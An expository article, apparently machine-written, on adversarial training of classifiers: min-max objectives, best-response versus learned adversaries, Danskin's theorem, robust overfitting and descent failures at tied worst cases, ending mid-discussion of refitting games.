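# Best-response and learned adversaries in adversarial training: does training have a fixed objective?

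## What is adversarial training, and what are the two kinds of adversary?

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model reliable when somebody is trying to make it fail. A second procedure, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model does badly, and the model (the learner) trains on those inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same scheme fits any setting where one procedure raises a loss that another lowers.

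### Loss, parameters and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training looks for a θ with a low average loss, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient at the new θ, and repeats.

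This recipe does not account for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), gives the example of a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after an attacker adds faint noise. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes θ to lower it.

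Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this with little compute. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. They explain that it works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which can be large when n is large even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

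On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, generating new attacks against the current version of the network as it trained, and the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Two networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, so the benefit comes from searching for damaging inputs rather than just disturbing the images.

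### The min-max problem

The standard formulation puts the search and the training into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For a given θ and a given image x, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. The expectation averages this loss over images and labels, and the outer minimum selects the θ that makes the average as small as possible. Δ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use, commonly all those that change no pixel by more than ε. This modelling choice is debatable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that sets of this type cannot represent many realistic kinds of variation in images.

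Taking the maximum over δ and the expectation over x and y leaves a quantity that depends only on θ, the worst-case loss φ(θ). A small φ(θ) means the average loss stays small even when the adversary makes the most damaging choice available for every image.

For a simple enough model one can write φ down. Logistic regression is a linear classifier with weights w, an offset b and labels y of +1 or −1, and its ordinary loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). An adversary that may move each coordinate of x by ε can push the score against the correct label by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The push is the same for every x. Following the derivation by Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst-case loss is therefore the average of

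$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))\big).$$

The formula no longer contains an adversary, so training this model against the worst case is ordinary training on a slightly harsher loss. Deep networks have no such formula, so an algorithm has to search for the maximum loss.

The idea of preparing for the worst case is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald outlined a general theory of statistical decisions in 1939 and connected it with game theory in 1945. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described a game in which an experimenter picks a decision rule and Nature picks the true distribution of the data. He conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the experimenter's risk, but thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did. This assumption is easier to justify when the adversary is a human attacker.

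Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that their procedure amounts to minimising a worst-case error, or to learning to play a game. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) made the min-max problem the training objective. Its algorithm computes a new perturbation for every example in every batch, then updates the network on the perturbed examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same problem to describe both attacks and defences, treating an attack as an attempt to solve the inner maximisation and a defence as an attempt to solve the outer minimisation.

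They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack than FGSM that takes many small gradient steps on the input, returning it to the allowed set after each one. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* still describes this robust-optimisation view as the dominant paradigm.

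### Games, and why the order of moves matters

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each player makes a choice and each player's result depends on all the choices. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss equals the other's gain, so a single payoff L describes both results. The learner tries to lower L and the adversary tries to raise it. A best response is an optimal choice given the other player's current choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

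The min-max problem contains an order of play. The learner commits to θ, and the adversary picks its perturbation knowing θ. Reversing the order gives max-min, in which the adversary commits and the learner adapts. Writing a for the adversary's choice, one inequality always holds (whenever these maxima and minima exist):

$$\max_{a}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,a)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{a} L(\theta,a)$$

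The proof begins with the fact that, for any θ and a, L(θ, a) is at most the largest payoff the adversary could get against that θ. Minimizing both sides over θ preserves the inequality and leaves a right-hand side that does not depend on a. The inequality therefore still holds when a is chosen to maximize the left-hand side, which means each player does at least as well moving second as moving first.

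Choosing second can help a great deal. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive whole number, and the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other. A player who hears the opponent's number before choosing can always name a higher one, so a player's payoff is −1 when choosing first and 1 when choosing second.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a smoother example, the payoff sin(x + y). For any x, the y-player can choose y to make the payoff 1, and for any y, the x-player can choose x to make it −1. No pair of choices does both, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. The two orders do give the same value when L is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the adversary's (and one of the two sets of choices is closed and bounded), but payoffs that involve neural networks seldom meet these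 conditions.

For this reason Jin and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for adversarial training, which is a sequential game in which someone picks a classifier and the attacker then looks for its weaknesses. Their target is a θ that minimises φ, together with a best response to that θ. Such a solution always exists when L is continuous and both sets of choices are closed and bounded, even if there is no Nash equilibrium.

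An experiment in *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) shows how much the order of moves matters. On MNIST digits with pixels between −1 and 1, FGSM with a step of 0.3 raised an undefended classifier's error from 2.6% to 98.3%. Hamm and Mehra then froze the attacked images and retrained the classifier with those images mixed into its data, which let the classifier move second. Its error on the original attack fell to 1.5%, but new FGSM examples computed against the retrained classifier raised its error sharply again.

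The attacking and retraining continued for 80 rounds. Each defence worked against the attack just before it but not necessarily against others. By the end, the classifier had become moderately robust to other rounds' attacks, though a method that took the attacker's reaction into account did better. The low error after each retraining was therefore poor evidence about φ, because the classifier had already been trained on that attack.

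### An adversary without memory and an adversary with a history

A best-response adversary solves its maximisation problem from scratch against the current learner at every training step. In the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, the training loop draws a batch of examples, finds the worst allowed perturbation of each one for the current θ, takes a gradient step on θ at the perturbed examples, and then discards the perturbations. In the 2017 experiments, the PGD search starts from a new random point each time an example comes up, so nothing carries over from one search to the next.

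Such an adversary has no memory of earlier training. Its response depends on θ and, where there are ties or random starts, on chance. The notes compare the method to data augmentation, which trains on randomly transformed copies of the data, but with a maximum over transformations instead of an average. They also warn against confusing it with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. PGD on a deep network only approximates an exact best response.

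A learned adversary has its own parameters, ω, which training adjusts gradually and usually carries over from one step to the next. Hamm and Mehra study one alongside their gradient attack. It is a neural network, trained to fool the classifier, that takes a clean image and produces a perturbed one in a single pass. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), the attacking network also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the two networks train jointly.

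The adversary does not have to be a network. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) looks for one perturbation that works on a broad class of images, and proposes updating the perturbation and the classifier simultaneously, with almost no extra computation. The attack from such an adversary at a given step depends on ω, which in turn depends on the earlier versions of the learner it has faced, the step sizes and its starting value. Two training runs could therefore reach the same θ and meet different attacks there.

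It is tempting to think that the parameters themselves make the difference, but they do something more limited. A single shared perturbation, or a network of modest size, can produce fewer attacks than a free choice for every image, so the worst it can do is at most as bad:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

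The left-hand side is a different worst-case loss, but it is still a function of θ alone. Retraining ω to its optimum after every learner step would give a best-response adversary with a smaller set of attacks. It matters more that ω moves only part of the way to its optimum after each step, so it still depends on its earlier values.

### A toy payoff, and what "fixed objective" means

One number on each side is enough to see this. Let the payoff be

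$$L(\theta,\omega)=\theta\,\omega,\qquad -1\le\omega\le 1,$$

with θ any real number. When θ is positive the best response is ω = 1, and when θ is negative it is ω = −1, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|, with its minimum at zero. The two orders of play agree, both giving the value 0, and the pair θ = 0, ω = 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. Wald's number game was hard because the order of play decided everything. That difficulty is absent here, and the two adversaries still come apart.

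Suppose θ = 0.5 and the learner takes gradient steps of size 0.1. With ω fixed, the gradient of θω with respect to θ is ω. A best-response adversary plays ω = 1, so the learner moves to θ = 0.4 and the worst-case loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Now suppose a learned adversary still has ω = −0.8, because θ was negative until recently and ω has not yet adjusted. The learner then moves to θ = 0.58. Its loss against this ω falls from −0.4 to −0.464, but its worst-case loss rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

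As a working definition, a fixed objective is a function of θ alone, settled before training, that the learner's updates lower. The payoff θω fails the first condition while ω is changing. The loss on Hamm and Mehra's frozen images fails the second, since each round of their experiment replaces the images with new ones that depend on how the last round went. The third condition is the difficult one. The worst-case loss |θ| meets the first two whichever adversary is in use, so whether it is a fixed objective depends on whether the learner's steps lower it.

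With a best-response adversary, the learner's updates do lower a fixed function of θ under certain conditions, by a classical result called Danskin's theorem. With a learned adversary, |θ| can rise, as it did in the step from 0.5 to 0.58, though some other function of θ might still fall. Jin and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They note that when one player descends and the other ascends, the combined update may not be the gradient of any function, and the two players can cycle. A learner that returns to earlier parameters cannot have lowered any fixed function of θ at every step in between.

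## Why does training on worst-case inputs lower one fixed loss?

The gradient of the worst-case loss φ(θ) is not obvious because φ contains a maximisation. Changing θ alters the loss on the current worst perturbation and can also alter which perturbation is worst. Adversarial training ignores the second effect and computes the gradient as though the perturbed image were an ordinary training image. A theorem that John Danskin published in a 1967 monograph on max-min problems gives conditions under which this shortcut yields exactly the gradient of φ.

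### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, L(θ, δ) is the loss under the perturbation δ, and φ(θ) is the maximum of L(θ, δ) over the allowed set Δ. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem requires Δ to be compact, which for image perturbations means closed and bounded. The usual box of perturbations that change no pixel by more than ε is compact. The theorem also requires L to be differentiable in θ for every allowed δ, with a gradient ∇_θ L(θ, δ) that is jointly continuous in θ and δ. L must be continuous in δ as well, so that the maximum exists.

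Under these conditions φ has a well-defined slope in every direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

Here Δ*(θ) is the set of worst cases at θ, meaning the perturbations that reach the maximum, and φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move along h. If there is only one worst case, δ*, the formula has nothing to choose between, and φ is differentiable at θ with

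$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

Moving along −∇φ(θ) therefore changes φ at the rate −‖∇φ(θ)‖², so a small enough step lowers φ unless the gradient is zero. When several inputs tie for the worst case, a step computed from only one of them may raise φ. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this possibility for language models.

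In practice, training averages the loss over many images. The adversary picks a perturbation for each image separately, so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the per-image gradients, each taken at that image's worst-case perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) writes out the formula. A random batch gives a noisy estimate of this gradient that is correct on average. A single step can still raise φ over the whole data set, as it can raise the loss in ordinary training.

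### Why the adversary's movement drops out

Suppose first that the worst case δ*(θ) varies smoothly with θ. Then φ(θ) = L(θ, δ*(θ)), and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The first term is the partial gradient, which treats the perturbation as fixed. The whole right-hand side is the total gradient, which also accounts for how the perturbation changes with θ. Danskin's formula contains only the partial gradient, so the remaining product has to be zero.

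If the worst case lies strictly inside the allowed set, ∇_δ L is zero there, since otherwise some small change to the perturbation would raise the loss. The worst case may move when θ changes, but because this gradient is zero, the move doesn't affect the loss to first order.

On the boundary, ∇_δ L need not be zero, because a larger perturbation might do more damage if the limit allowed it. For the ε-box, the product of slope and movement is still zero for every pixel. A pixel strictly between its limits has zero slope, and a pixel at its limit with a non-zero slope stays there when θ changes slightly, because the slope keeps its sign. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ instead, the gradient points straight out of the ball. The worst case can then move only along the surface, at right angles to the gradient, so the product is again zero.

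A variant of the toy payoff covers both situations. Let L(θ, ω) = θω − ω²/2, again with −1 ≤ ω ≤ 1. When |θ| < 1, the best response is ω = θ, so the adversary moves exactly as far as the learner. Then φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ, and the partial gradient of L in θ is ω, which also equals θ. At θ = 2, the best response is ω = 1, where the payoff is still rising in ω at a rate of 1. But ω stays at 1 when θ shifts a little, so φ(θ) = θ − 1/2 near θ = 2, and both gradients equal 1.

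Making the step in θ ten times smaller makes the adversary's contribution to the rise in φ a hundred times smaller. Going from θ = 0.5 to 0.6 raises φ by 0.055, of which 0.050 would occur with ω held at 0.5 and 0.005 comes from the adversary's adjustment. Going from 0.5 to 0.51 raises φ by 0.00505, of which 0.00005 comes from the adjustment.

In general δ*(θ) may not vary smoothly, and the theorem does not need it to. Move from θ to θ + th with t > 0, and let δ_t be a worst case at the new parameters. The new worst-case loss is at least what the old perturbation δ* achieves there, and the old worst-case loss is at least what δ_t would have achieved at θ. Hence

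$$L(\theta+th,\delta^*)-L(\theta,\delta^*)\;\le\;\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta+th,\delta_t)-L(\theta,\delta_t).$$

Each outer expression is the change in loss with the perturbation held fixed. When we divide by t and let t shrink to zero, the left side tends to h·∇_θ L(θ, δ*). If δ* is the only worst case, compactness implies that δ_t tends to δ*, and the joint continuity of the gradient then gives the right side the same limit. The slope of φ in the direction h must therefore equal that limit. Economists call results of this kind envelope theorems, because the graph of φ is the upper envelope of the graphs of L(·, δ), one for each δ.

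Goodfellow and colleagues noted that gradient descent with the fast gradient sign method does not let the model anticipate how the adversary will react to new parameters, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations, which do let learning account for the reaction, but found a much weaker regularising effect. By the argument above, the adversary's reaction has no first-order effect on the loss when the attack finds an exact and unique worst case, but this is not guaranteed when the attack is inexact.

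### The toy payoff, step by step

In the original toy payoff, L = θω, the only best response to a non-zero θ is ω = sign(θ), so a learner with step size η makes the update

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta).$$

The worst-case loss |θ| falls by η per step until it is no larger than η. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.54, θ goes through 0.44, 0.34, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.04, then alternates between −0.06 and 0.04. From any non-zero θ with |θ| < η, the next value has absolute value η − |θ|, so θ stays within η of zero.

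The worst-case loss rises in the step from 0.04 to −0.06, but this does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decrease only for a small enough step. At θ = 0.04, any step shorter than 0.08 would have lowered |θ|. Shrinking η over time narrows the band. The earlier rise, when the stale adversary pushed θ from 0.5 to 0.58, was different because the step had the wrong sign, so no choice of η would have prevented it.

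### A linear classifier, where the adversary disappears

The formula given earlier for logistic regression relies on the attack being able to push the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, which one can check by hand. Call y(w·x + b) the margin; the loss falls as the margin rises. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to it. Coordinate i contributes y w_i δ_i, which is at least −ε|w_i| and reaches that value at δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i). Adding up the coordinates gives a lowest possible margin of

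$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0), b = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the clean margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 3, so the worst margin should be 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1) reaches this margin by moving x to (0.9, 0.1), where the score is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Substituting the worst margin into the logistic loss gives the earlier formula.

Danskin's theorem is easy to verify here. Let ℓ be the loss as a function of the margin and ℓ′ its slope at the worst margin. Differentiating the closed form with respect to w gives ℓ′ · (yx − ε sign(w)). Holding the worst input x′ = x − εy sign(w) fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss there gives ℓ′ · yx′, which is equal because y² = 1. The worst input is at a corner of the box and stays there until some weight changes sign. When w_i is exactly zero, every allowed value of δ_i gives the same loss, and this is where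 |w_i| has its kink.

Other limits on the attack replace ‖w‖₁ by the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·δ can take over perturbations of size one. As *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) sets out, the sum of absolute values is dual to the largest absolute value, and Euclidean length is dual to itself. Squared loss also has a closed form. The attack can enlarge every prediction error by ε‖w‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm, and squaring and summing over n examples yields the objective in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019):

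$$\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|_2^2+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\|Xw-y\|_1+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2}\|w\|_*^2$$

Each row of X is an input, and y now lists the target values. The last term looks like an ordinary penalty on large weights, but the middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the errors.

The logistic version also differs from a weight penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues note that ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so its influence can fade once the model classifies its examples by a wide margin, whereas a penalty added outside the loss stays active. The logistic objective is convex in w and b, so every local minimum is a global one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this structure to rewrite the problem as a smooth one with a constraint, then runs projected gradient descent on the weights without an attack loop.

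### What descent does not guarantee

Danskin's theorem describes the slopes of the worst-case loss at one value of θ. It gives no usable step size and does not exclude local minima or long flat regions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem that assumes L is convex in θ for every perturbation. The worst-case loss is then also convex, and the gradient at any one worst case is a subgradient, which can replace the gradient at a kink. Subgradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate can reach a global minimum. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption.

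Even the lowest reachable value of φ may be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same architecture could produce an accurate classifier. Larger networks reached lower loss on attacked training images.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss on attacked training images throughout training, for networks with enough capacity. The MNIST attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 within ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 attack took 7 steps of size 2 within ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Both curves fell steadily, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever the learner's step size decreased. The paper presents this as evidence that training was solving the min-max problem. The curves show the loss that PGD found, which cannot exceed the true worst-case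 loss φ, so they are direct evidence that the attack's loss fell and indirect evidence about φ.

They also admit that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for their networks. PGD finds only approximate maximisers, and the loss is not continuously differentiable because the networks use ReLU and max-pooling units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, which has kinks where two values tie. They argue that these kinks have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one, so training will not meet them in practice.

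That reply is weaker than it looks, because the adversary does not choose points at random. Within any region where a ReLU network is linear, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, so its maximum over that region is at the region's edge, which is either the limit of the allowed set or a kink. An extreme example is the payoff −|δ − θ|, which two ReLUs can compute. The worst case is always δ = θ, which is on the kink, and φ is constant at zero, yet the gradient just to either side is +1 or −1. How much this matters for a real image classifier is an empirical question, but the falling curves suggest that it does not stop training from making progress.

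### Robust overfitting

The worst-case loss can fall on the training images without falling on new ones. Training averages φ over a finite set of images, which it revisits many times, while the goal is a low average over all images that might occur. Both averages depend only on θ, but the descent argument applies only to the average over the training images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how far the two can diverge. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error under a 10-step PGD attack on held-out test images. Shortly after the first cut in the learner's step size, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error reached a low of 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust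 overfitting and found it on four data sets:

| Data set | Largest pixel change | Lowest test error under attack | Test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

This is unlike ordinary deep learning, where test performance usually keeps improving with longer training. Larger networks did better overall but still lost robustness late in training, and more gradual step-size schedules smoothed the decline but did not prevent it. The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. They set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that best resisted attacks on those images. Its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version chosen using the test set. Penalties on the weights and standard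 image augmentations did worse on their own, with final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Early stopping also let plain PGD training match TRADES, a newer method whose reported advantage had depended on an early checkpoint.

All of this is consistent with a fixed objective. The loss function was the same in the last epoch as in the first, and training kept lowering it, but after some point a lower loss no longer helped on new images.

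More data narrows the gap. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) expanded the CIFAR-10 training set with images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. With no generated images, test accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell 9.2 points from its peak by the end of training. The fall was 4.9 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.2 points with 500,000. With 20 million, longer training raised final accuracy from 64.8% after 400 epochs to 68.4% after 2,400. These results fit the widely held view that the original training set is too small for robust learning, though the paper describes the cause as still debated.

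*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes diffusion-generated data as arguably the most effective remedy so far. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the overfitting is much milder when perturbations are limited to 2/255 than at the larger limits common in research. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), it also occurs when the adversary shifts the whole data distribution instead of individual images, chiefly because that formulation ignores the statistical error of learning from a finite sample.

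## When can an exact worst case still give a bad update?

Even when the adversary finds the exact worst case, the learner's next update may not lower φ. This can happen when several perturbations tie for the worst case and the learner responds to only one of them, or when the learner takes a large step against an attack that was the worst case only at the starting point. In both cases φ is still the same function, but the update does not meet the third part of the working definition, which is that the learner's updates lower φ.

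### Ties for the worst case

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from Danskin's theorem. Take any worst case δ* and let g be the gradient of the loss there, ∇_θ L(θ, δ*). If g is not zero, the corollary claims, then −g is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along −g lowers φ. The proof puts h = g into Danskin's formula:

$$\varphi'(\theta;g)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} g^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)\;\ge\;\|g\|^2>0$$

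The inequality holds because δ* is itself one of the perturbations in the maximum. It proves that φ rises along g. Where φ is smooth, this is enough, since the slope along −g is then the negative of the slope along g. At a kink the two slopes are separate quantities. The function |θ| rises in both directions from zero, for instance. To find out what happens along −g, one has to put −g into the formula:

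$$\varphi'(\theta;-g)=-\min_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} g^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

This is negative only if g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied worst case. The condition always holds when there is a single worst case, because the minimum is then ‖g‖². With ties, φ rises if even one of the gradients has a negative inner product with g.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error and gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They state that a step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example may raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) had already repeated the corollary. It makes the same mistake of treating a positive slope along d as if it meant that −d leads downhill, although it adds that its own problem does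 not meet the theorem's assumptions.

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course by one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates the error with the earlier toy payoff, θω with ω between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every ω gives a payoff of zero, so all are exact worst cases. Choosing ω = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and the corollary then implies that moving θ below zero lowers |θ|, when in fact it raises |θ|. This refutes the corollary, but the learner loses little because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

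A tie can also spoil a step when a better one is available. Suppose there are two parameters and two possible attacks, with losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂. (Adding the same constant to both would make them positive without changing anything below.) The worst-case loss is

$$\varphi(\theta)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|.$$

At (0, 0) both attacks give a loss of zero. The first has gradient (1, 2), so a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss under the first attack falls to −0.5, but the loss under the second rises to −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, and so does φ. A smaller step does not help, since a step of size η raises φ by 3η. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, 0), where both losses are −0.1.

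The next step in the example starts at (−0.1, −0.2), where the second attack is the only worst case. Its gradient is (1, −2), so a step of 0.1 against it leads to (−0.2, 0), where φ = −0.2. Two averaged steps would have reached the same point. If the adversary keeps returning one attack at a time, φ goes through 0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, so it rises at every other step but falls by 0.1 per step on average. This is normal for subgradient methods on convex functions, and φ is convex here. Deep networks are not guaranteed to behave this way, but the example shows that an update can fail to lower φ without training failing.

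### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It computes many worst cases instead of one and combines their gradients to find a direction in which φ decreases.

Such a direction, if one exists, can be found from the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied worst cases, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Let v be the shortest of these averages. Every tied gradient u then satisfies v·u ≥ ‖v‖², because otherwise moving from v slightly towards u would give a shorter average. A small step along −v therefore lowers the loss under every tied attack, unless v is zero. In that case no direction lowers all of the losses, as with the toy payoff at θ = 0.

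With the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), the shortest average and the plain average are both (1, 0). They differ when the search finds one attack more often than the other. If it returns the first attack twice and the second once, the plain average is (1, 2/3). Its inner product with (1, −2) is −1/3, so a step against this average would raise the loss under the second attack. The shortest average remains (1, 0) however many duplicates the search returns.

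On a small synthetic problem, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better directions than a PGD adversary. On CIFAR-10, they found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation. These restrictions bring the network closer to the theorem's assumptions. A ReLU has a kink, so it isn't smooth. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the others and the adversary can no longer treat each image separately.

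On networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, which are closer to what people use, PGD training still performed better than the method that looks for descent directions. Latorre and colleagues report this as a limitation that current theory cannot explain. It is evidence against the view that missing descent directions hold adversarial training back.

DDi did not transfer well to text either. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested it on language classifiers, including a DeBERTa model trained to classify film reviews. Under one word-substitution attack, accuracy was 20.4% after ordinary training, 26.7% after PGD training and 61.1% after DDi. But the DDi model gave its predicted class nearly 100% probability on almost every input, which left the attack with very little signal to guide its search.

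The paper traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Adding only this step to PGD training gave 64.5%, more than DDi itself. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers rescaled the models' scores to make the probabilities less extreme. In these experiments, the apparent robustness came from the normalisation rather than a better descent direction. The experiments covered only text, so they don't show whether normalisation also contributed to the CIFAR-10 results.

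### How often do ties matter?

Exact ties should be rare in a deep network, but near-ties can also cause bad updates because training steps have finite length. In the example with two attacks, suppose training starts at (0, 0.05) instead of (0, 0). The first attack is then the only worst case, φ is 0.1, and the corollary holds, but a step of 0.1 raises φ to 0.2. Only steps shorter than about 0.067 lower φ. Starting ten times closer to the tie makes that limit ten times smaller.

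There is some evidence that near-ties are common. Cevher's slides for a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show the results of attacking the same image from different random starts. The perturbations ended up far apart, but their losses clustered around a value much higher than the loss on the clean image. Cevher concludes that optimised perturbations are typically not unique.

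This doesn't show how often ties spoil an update. PGD may have stopped at different local maxima, none of them the true worst case. Even an exact tie does harm only when the gradients with respect to θ conflict. If the gradients in the example were (2, 1) and (2, −1), their inner product would be 3 instead of −3, and a small step against either one would lower both losses. Perturbations that look very different can still push the parameters in similar directions. To find out how often ties do harm, one would have to measure these inner products or recompute the worst-case loss after each step.

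Some ties are harmless. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero when an example's margin is above 1. If the margin stays above 1 under every allowed perturbation, all perturbations tie and all their gradients are zero, so the choice among them does not affect the update.

Cevher remarks in the lecture course that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The steadily falling curves that Mądry and colleagues plotted also suggest this. It seems fair to regard the corollary as false and the damage to ordinary image training as probably small, though we can't determine the size of the damage from the theorem.

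### Refitting the learner to every attack

An update can also be bad because the learner fits the current attack too fully. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study training in which both players give best responses in turn. The adversary finds the worst perturbation of every example against the current model, and the learner then finds the best model for those perturbed examples. This full refit may move θ so far that those perturbations are no longer the worst.

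Their model is a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. Each feature x_i has mean yμ_i, and the features are independent given the label. The learner minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The adversary may move each feature by up to ε, and its worst-case attack is the closed form from earlier, −yε sign(w). Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relation to the label.

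If a single feature has μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and a positive weight, the attack moves the feature's mean in the positive class from 0.1 to −0.2. The feature still predicts the label, but with the opposite sign, so a full refit makes the weight negative. The attack then raises the mean from its original 0.1 to 0.4. The next refit makes the weight positive, and the attack moves the mean back to −0.2.

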